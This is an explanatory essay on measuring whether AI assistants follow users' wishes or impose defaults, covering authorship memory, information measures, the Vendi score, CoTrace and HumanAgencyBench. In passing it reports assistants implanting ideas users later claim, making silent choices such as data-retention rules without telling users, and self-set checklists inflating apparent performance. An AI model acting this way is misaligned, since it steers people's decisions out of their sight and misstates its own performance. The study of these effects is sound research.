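Even an accurate disclosure fades from memory. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people came up with 40 short ideas for practical problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the ocean, and wrote a sentence about each one. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in all four combinations. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said whether they had come up with each idea alone or with the AI.

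| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Person alone | 92.4% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% |
| Person alone | With AI | 64.0% |
| With AI | Person alone | 37.7% |

When people had put the AI's idea into their own words, they claimed the idea as their own in about 62% of cases. They were less accurate than if they had guessed, which would have been right half of the time. They were nearly as confident in these answers as in their answers about work they had done entirely alone (80 compared with 85 on a scale of 100), but more confident answers were no more likely to be right. Ram and colleagues use the term "induced intents" for suggestions that users come to believe were their own ideas.

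The experiment made remembering fairly hard, because participants produced 40 ideas in one session about problems the researchers had set. A restaurateur would probably remember a decision about her own business better. But the arrangement that confused people most is also a natural way to use an assistant. The assistant might suggest a deposit for large bookings, and she might like the idea and write the policy herself. By the spring, she may defend the deposit to an annoyed guest as something she had always wanted.

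Her memory is therefore poor evidence of who made the choice, and a label that disappears when she clicks "accept" can't remind her later. A lasting record could be as short as "Deposit of $10 for groups of six or more: suggested by the assistant on 3 March, approved by you". If she saw that record, she could reconsider the deposit as advice she once took. Wei and colleagues want researchers to test whether showing people such a history strengthens their sense of ownership. It might instead weaken hers by reminding her how many of the decisions she had only approved.

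## How to test whether an output reflects the user or the model's defaults

A company can't find out whether its assistant follows users or gives them defaults just by asking users, because people often misremember which ideas were theirs. Measuring satisfaction is no better, since a restaurateur may love a terracotta home page that any other owner would also have received. Among the 73 student websites, satisfaction showed no detectable link with distinctiveness. Checking whether the page matches what the restaurateur wanted is more informative, but a default also matches what many people want by chance.

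### Eight owners and one request

Suppose eight restaurant owners send an assistant the same one-sentence request for a home page. Four want a dark page and four want a light one, but they stated these preferences only in earlier conversations. A model that always returns a dark page matches four of the eight preferences. If six owners had wanted dark pages, the same model would have matched six, even though its output still wouldn't have depended on what they wanted.

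Conditional mutual information can distinguish a lucky default from a response to the user. It measures how much somebody who already knows the request can learn about the user from the output. If X is the request, U is what the user wants and Y is a feature of the output, such as the background, then

I(U; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, U)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, so a fair coin toss has 1 bit and an outcome known in advance has 0. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the background for someone who knows only the request. H(Y | X, U) is the uncertainty that remains once they also know what the user wants.

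The always-dark model's output is certain from the start, so it carries 0 − 0 = 0 bits about the user. A model that has learned each owner's preference returns four dark pages and four light ones, and the owner's wish determines which she gets, so its output carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If a model tosses a coin for each page, its pages are just as varied, but its output carries 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

If a model gets the background right for three of the four owners in each group, it matches six of the eight owners, and its choices carry 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits about their preferences. If six owners wanted dark pages, the always-dark model would also match six, but its choices would still carry 0 bits.

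A tester has to check that the outputs match what users want as well as measure the information they carry, because a model that gives every owner the opposite of what she wants also carries 1 bit. A good assistant should also sometimes set aside a preference it has on record. *PairPref* (2026) tests this by keeping the preference and the request the same and changing the situation, so that the preference should guide only one of the two answers. For example, an owner who likes dark pages probably doesn't want a black background on a menu she prints every week.

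The tester gives the model the same request from different users and records which features of the output change. If the palette changes from owner to owner but the booking provider never does, the palette may reflect the owners. The provider carries no information about them, though it could still be the right choice for all of them.

### Ruling out chance, wording and stereotypes

A model's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) had nine models answer 497 prompts five times each. The value of an answer to an average user varied about as much between repeated attempts as a model's particular strength varied between prompts (standard deviations of 0.56 and 0.54). With only one page per owner, a model that chooses at random could therefore appear to tailor its pages to their owners, so the tester needs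 several pages for each owner.

Shuffling the pages among the owners shows how easily a match could arise by luck. There are 70 ways to give four dark and four light pages to eight owners, and only one matches every owner, so a perfect match would happen by luck about 1.4% of the time. But if the tester checks 50 unrelated features, a perfect match by luck on at least one of them is slightly more likely than not.

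Adding information about a user also changes the wording and length of the prompt. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) controlled for this when comparing GPT-5.1 with a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on programming requests. For a user described as a beginner, GPT-5.1's answer won 3% of the time with the original prompts and 6% after a neutral rewording. Adding one to three words about the user, such as "simple", raised this to 16%, and a full description to 77%. Rewording alone therefore explains little of the change.

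Another control is to give the assistant somebody else's notes. *Less Is Personal* (2026) swapped whole user profiles and replaced single records with similar ones from other users. If the restaurateur's page stays the same when another owner's notes replace hers, the assistant was using the notes only as examples of what restaurants want.

An output may also reflect the user's group instead of the individual user. In *Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Designed GUI* (2026), a model designed an interface for technology students with vibrant colours, compact navigation and abbreviations, and one for senior academics with more emphasis on clarity. The designs reflected each group, but a student who dislikes bright colours would have received them anyway. To detect this, the tester has to compare outputs for different users within the same group.

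If another model is the judge, feigned familiarity with the user can also raise an output's score. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about her. A judge scoring personalisation gave the result 1.78 points, more than double the 0.81 for an ordinary answer, though both scores were low.

To prevent this, Spohn and colleagues assign tastes to simulated users at random. Users who write enthusiastically might prefer persuasive answers in one run and dislike them in the next. A matrix C turns a user's traits a into preferences p = Ca, and an answer y earns

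r = Σⱼ pⱼ Jⱼ(y)

where Jⱼ(y) is how strongly the judge finds style j in the answer. Each entry in C averages zero across runs. A model that ignores the user therefore has an expected score of exactly zero, even if the judge favours long or formal answers. The most successful method in their experiments predicted the user's favourite style from her past prompts and told the model to use it. At best, it improved the score for 1.79 users for every one whose score it lowered. Real tastes aren't random, so a stereotype that earns nothing in this test may still help some real users.

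The judge also needs to know the user. *UXBench Pro* (2026) found that an evaluator preferred the unpersonalised answer in 62.5% of comparisons when it couldn't see the user's profile, and in 54.8% when it could. The restaurateur is the safest judge of her own page, provided she doesn't know which version used her notes.

### Changing the brief instead of the user

In the reverse test, the tester varies the brief and looks for features that stay the same. For example, they might ask for home pages for a taco truck, a law firm, a toy shop and a funeral director, with no notes about any of them. If all four pages have a large banner above a row of rounded cards, that layout is probably a default. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) reports that webpages from language models tend to share one particular look and structure.

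A feature that stays the same across all four businesses may still be a good choice. They all need a telephone number that visitors can find, and putting it somewhere unusual wouldn't help any of them. The test only produces a list of possible defaults, which somebody then has to compare with what each business needs.

The tester can also look for the source of a default. If the cards disappear when the same model runs in a different product, they probably came from the first product's templates. If they disappear when a different model runs in the same product, the model is the more likely source. Sometimes both contribute, as when a model always picks the same template from a product's library of fifty.

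### Counting distinct results with the Vendi score

With hundreds of pages, the tester needs a number for how varied they are. The Vendi score is one way to calculate effective diversity. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a table K that lists the similarity of every pair of n items, with 1 for identical items and 0 for unrelated ones. They divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which are never negative and add up to 1. When every pair is either identical or unrelated, the eigenvalues above zero are simply the share of items in each group. The score is

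Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where terms with λᵢ = 0 count as zero. For four pages, it works out like this:

| Four pages | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Three identical, one unrelated | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 |
| All unrelated | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |

The score also accounts for partial resemblance. Two pages with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, so they count as 1.75 distinct pages. The score needs no outside reference collection, but it depends entirely on how the tester measures similarity. It also can't distinguish useful variety from rubbish, so Friedman and Dieng recommend using it alongside a measure of quality.

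*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting called the order, which controls how much rare items count. The standard score has order 1. At order 2, the score is 1 divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so the set with three identical pages scores 1.6 instead of 1.75. Boussioux and colleagues used order 2 for their estimate of about 12 distinct designs, so that estimate isn't directly comparable with a standard Vendi score.

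Part of the variety in a collection of outputs comes from the requests. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) splits the Vendi score, a measure of variety, into two factors: the variety that follows the prompts and the variety that the model adds when prompts are similar. The paper compares two sets of pictures of a dog and a bird. One set shows many breeds under similar prompts, and the other shows the same dog and bird in many different scenes. The ordinary score is higher for the second set, but the factor that measures the model's own contribution is higher for the first.

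The same calculation works with users' wishes in place of prompts. The next table applies it to the eight owners, comparing pages only by whether they are dark or light and counting dark and light pages as unrelated. The calculation assumes that the coin-tossing model splits its pages evenly within each group.

| Model | Owners matched | Information about the wish | Vendi score | Variety among owners with the same wish |
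|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dark | 4 of 8 | 0 bits | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 4 of 8 | 0 bits | 2 | 2 |
| Learns each preference | 8 of 8 | 1 bit | 2 | 1 |
| Gives each owner the opposite | 0 of 8 | 1 bit | 2 | 1 |

Three of these models have the same Vendi score, but only one gives the owners what they wanted. A low score is just as ambiguous, because if all eight owners had wanted dark pages, the always-dark model would have scored 1 and matched every owner's wishes. To show that a model overrode people's intentions, the tester has to know what they wanted. The tester can then describe the wishes and the finished pages with the same checklist and compute a Vendi score for each set. If the wishes amount to six distinct designs and the pages to two, the assistant has lost distinctions that mattered to the owners.

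### How much of a text came from the prompt

All of these tests need many outputs. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a measure for a single text. They use a language model to calculate the probability of the text y with and without the user's input x. The human contribution is

φ = [log p(y | x) − log p(y)] / [−log p(y)]

The human contribution to a text is the percentage by which the user's input reduces the text's surprisal, a measure in bits of how improbable the text is under the model. If a text has a surprisal of 100 bits without the user's prompt and 40 bits with it, the human contribution is 60%.

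In real conversations, one request to edit a text scored 92.86%, and one request for creative writing scored 16.14%. Xie and colleagues also asked people which of two examples contained more human contribution, and the answers matched the measure for about 96% of 1,500 pairs. These comparisons were relatively easy because the researchers had excluded pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.1.

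The measure counts information without weighing its importance. The essay that lost its "perhaps" in a grammar edit would still score very high, because nearly every other word could have come from the student's draft. A restaurant owner who types "no online bookings" has made one of the most important decisions about her site, but those three words may add little to the score of a long page. Xie and colleagues warn against treating the score as a measure of creativity or authorship.

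### How CoTrace follows a decision through a conversation

A final text can also hide who made the decisions behind it. A student may type every word of an essay after the assistant has suggested its thesis. Another student may dictate every point and use the assistant only as a typist. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a system called CoTrace to tell such cases apart using the conversation log. Language models carry out most of its four steps:

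1. CoTrace divides the conversation into separate actions, such as asking, suggesting or writing code, and identifies the results the participants are working towards. It labels each action as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither.
2. For each result, it extracts the requirements, which are single conditions that somebody could check with a yes or no. It records who created, revised or deleted each one.
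3. It looks for earlier actions that influenced each requirement. An embedding comparison picks out likely candidates, and a model judges whether the influence was direct, indirect or absent. Indirect influence scores 1 to 3 and direct influence 4 or 5.
4. It adds up these scores for each participant, separately for shaping and for carrying out.

Suppose the restaurateur mentions that many of her guests are elderly, and the assistant replies that the menu text must be at least 18 points. The assistant created the requirement and scores 5. If the judge treats her remark as a strong indirect influence on the goal, she scores 3. The assistant's share of shaping this requirement is then 5/(5+3), or 62.5%, even though it would not have come up without her remark.

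Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 public conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models did 11% to 26% of the work of shaping goals, depending on the task, and nearly all of the work of carrying them out. They rarely set the overall aim, but contributed more to subgoals and most to specific requirements. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. In technical work, they added some kinds of requirements that users seldom specified, such as checks for correctness.

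Researchers examined 30 requirements that users had created under the assistant's indirect influence. In 18 of them, the user was responding to something the assistant had just produced, such as a draft. CoTrace records this influence but doesn't show whether the draft revealed a preference the user already had or created a new one.

### What vague requests do to the assistant's share

The researchers then had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro play both the user and the assistant. In ordinary sessions, the assistant contributed 31% of the requirements. Its share rose to 70% when the simulated user gave only vague hints about what she wanted, and to 51% when she asked leading questions, such as whether the assistant could look into a topic. Each condition had 96 sessions. The researchers also report results separately for two kinds of assistant, where vague hints raised the share by 32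 and 18 percentage points. Both gains are smaller than the overall gain of 39, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Assistants that had to send a message before each use of a tool contributed 43% of the requirements, while those that could act without one contributed 24%. Kim and colleagues conclude that communication gives an assistant more opportunities to shape the goal. But CoTrace counts only requirements that somebody states in the conversation, so an assistant that discloses its choices can appear to take more control than one that makes them silently. For example, an assistant's share rises if it tells the restaurateur that it will keep guests' details for a year, but not if it writes the same rule into the code without comment.

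The simulations also show why a checklist of requirements can overstate an assistant's performance. The finished work met 75% of the requirements the assistant had created and 63% of those the user had created. But the assistant had announced and met more than a third of its requirements in the same turn. Without those, its rate fell to 62%. The number of requirements set was unrelated to the quality of the final result.

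### What people made of their own logs

Ten frequent AI users planned a trip with a language model, rated who had contributed what, studied CoTrace's analysis of their conversation, and then rated the contributions again. Their rating of their own part in carrying out the work fell by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Their average ratings for shaping the goals changed much less, rising 0.2 points for themselves and falling 0.4 for the model, because some people's ratings went up and others' went down. Nine of the ten said they had noticed something new. One said they agreed with the final plan but "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

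With so few people, these averages are only rough. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have moved their ratings towards the numbers on the screen, and a changed rating isn't necessarily more accurate. One participant objected that the tool gave no credit for choosing among the assistant's suggestions. That is a serious omission for studying ownership, because a restaurateur who rejects four palettes and keeps the fifth has made a decision, even if she typed only one word.

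In a smaller exercise, two graduate students acted as teaching assistants and reviewed other students' logs with CoTrace. They identified broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one gave a student's work 0 and the other left the score at 100. They could see from the log how the student had worked, but they still had to decide how much help was acceptable.

One of the researchers checked CoTrace's output by hand and found that 92% of the extracted requirements and 95% of the influence labels were valid. The check covered only what CoTrace had extracted, so it doesn't show how many requirements CoTrace missed. The results also depended on which model served as judge. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet linked requirements to largely the same actions, with an average overlap of 70%, but the overlap with a small Llama model was only 28%. The main findings mostly survived when the researchers added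 random errors to the labels, which is reassuring about occasional mistakes but less so about a judge that consistently misses the same kind of decision.

### HumanAgencyBench

CoTrace needs a record of a particular person's work. *HumanAgencyBench* instead tests how an assistant tends to behave, using 3,000 invented requests. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, define human agency as a person's capacity to shape her future willfully by acting in her environment. They test six behaviours that they believe support it, with 500 requests for each:

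| Behaviour | What the invented user does | Average score of 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for something but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Presents a paragraph containing one false statement | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to follow it | 39.2% |
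| Encourage learning | Asks for help in reaching an answer without being told it | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a relationship, such as making the model a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Every response starts with 10 points, and OpenAI's o3 acts as judge and deducts points for listed faults. In the learning tests, a response loses 7 points for giving the final answer, 5 for giving a method that requires no thought from the user, and 4 for asking no guiding questions. The minimum score is zero, and a clear and correct explanation may earn nothing. That is fair enough in these tests because the user has asked for guidance rather than the answer.

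No developer did best on everything. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25%, while Meta's scored 56%. Twelve older models almost never asked clarifying questions, but GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scored between 62% and 81% on asking them. Newer models weren't always better. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13% on social boundaries, while three versions of Claude 3.5 scored about 90%. All of these models are more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence of how current assistants compare.

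Some results were also fragile. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67% for clarifying questions, but almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit, lowered its score. Assistants in real products receive many such additions.

The researchers had 468 people assess 900 of the responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The model was therefore closer to the consensus than a typical person was, but the consensus was very weak because people disagreed so much.

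Part of this disagreement probably concerns values, which the rubrics settle in advance. Under the rubric for important decisions, a model scores higher if it declines to decide, even though the user has asked it to decide and given reasons. But choosing to delegate is arguably an exercise of agency too. Under the rubric for clarifying questions, a sensible guess scores lower than a question, but an experienced user may have left a detail open on purpose and prefer to correct the result. Sturgeon and colleagues discuss such objections and discourage treating the scores as a ranking or a target. The benchmark applies one view of agency to every company's models, unlike tests of whether models follow their developers' rules. It also covers only single replies to invented users, so it can't show whether any real user's result reflects what she wanted.

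### What people accept and what they change

How users treat an assistant's suggestions is also evidence. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures for writing tools that suggest the next passage. Acceptance rate is the share of suggestions that pass every one of a series of checks, from basic correctness to style and meaning. Editing distance measures how much the writer changes a suggestion, giving more weight to corrections of fact and meaning than to small changes of wording.

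The editing distance correlated more strongly with the time people spent on corrections (0.69) than a plain count of changed characters did (0.59). The evidence for the acceptance rate was weaker. Its verdicts matched experts' decisions in 69% to 82% of 1,200 cases, depending on which model applied the checks, but after correction for chance, agreement was only 0.15 to 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. This can happen when one verdict is much more common than the other, which makes it easy to match the experts by chance.

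In a study with 30 writers, participants accepted 19% of suggestions when the tool used only the nearby text, 22% when it also used their earlier reactions, and 28% when it also adapted when and how it made suggestions. The increase from 19% to 22% is small but consistent with the tool learning about the writers. The increase to 28% is harder to interpret, because a tool can raise its acceptance rate by making suggestions only where the next words are easy to predict.

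Accepting a suggestion, like keeping a default, is weak evidence of what the user intended. Fang and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their simulations by comparing suggestions with the text that actually came next in 60 articles. Even then, the author might have preferred a suggestion that differs from the original.

Edits are better evidence of a user's choices than acceptances, because someone who rewrites a sentence has at least noticed it. But the number of edits can mislead. A restaurant owner may change twenty adjectives in her family's story and miss a false opening date, or she may change her cancellation policy by deleting the word "free" from "free cancellation."

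### A practical protocol

Suppose a company wants to test its website builder with twelve restaurant owners. It could combine these methods in six steps:

1. Screen the assistant with short invented requests that lack crucial information, to see whether it ever asks. This is cheap, but it shows nothing about any real owner's wishes.
2. Before the owners see a page, have each of them state what she wants for a fixed list of features, with "no view yet" as a possible answer. This misses wishes she can't put into words, and the list may prompt preferences she didn't have.
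3. Send one fixed request with each owner's own notes, then with another owner's notes, five times each. Calculate which features carry information about the owners, and compare the results with shuffled pages. Then let each owner choose between a page based on her own notes and one based on somebody else's, without knowing which is which. If the notes make no difference, about six of the twelve will choose their own, and ten or more will do so only about 2% of the time. This step misses anything a page doesn't show, such as how long the site keeps guests' details.
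4. Send briefs for very different businesses and list the features that stay the same. Compare the effective diversity of the pages with that of the owners' stated wishes. This can reveal defaults, but not whether they are good ones.
5. Trace the stated requirements through the conversation logs, and have a developer read the code and settings for choices that nobody mentioned. The logs miss the silent choices, and the developer may overlook a rule that should be there but isn't.
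6. Record what the owners accept and edit. Afterwards, show each of them the silent choices with the largest consequences, alongside one or two alternatives and without marking the current one. This reduces the pull of the default, but an owner with no opinion may still pick at random.

Simulated owners would make the whole test cheaper, but they are a poor substitute for real ones in steps 3 and 6, which aim to learn what particular people want. A model can predict a person's judgements fairly well without capturing the reasons behind them. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), models that imitated individual evaluators did much better than chance, but not significantly better than a rule that always predicted each evaluator's most frequent answer. A simulated restaurateur could likewise choose dark pages every time because the real one usually does, and be wrong when she wants a menu printed on white.
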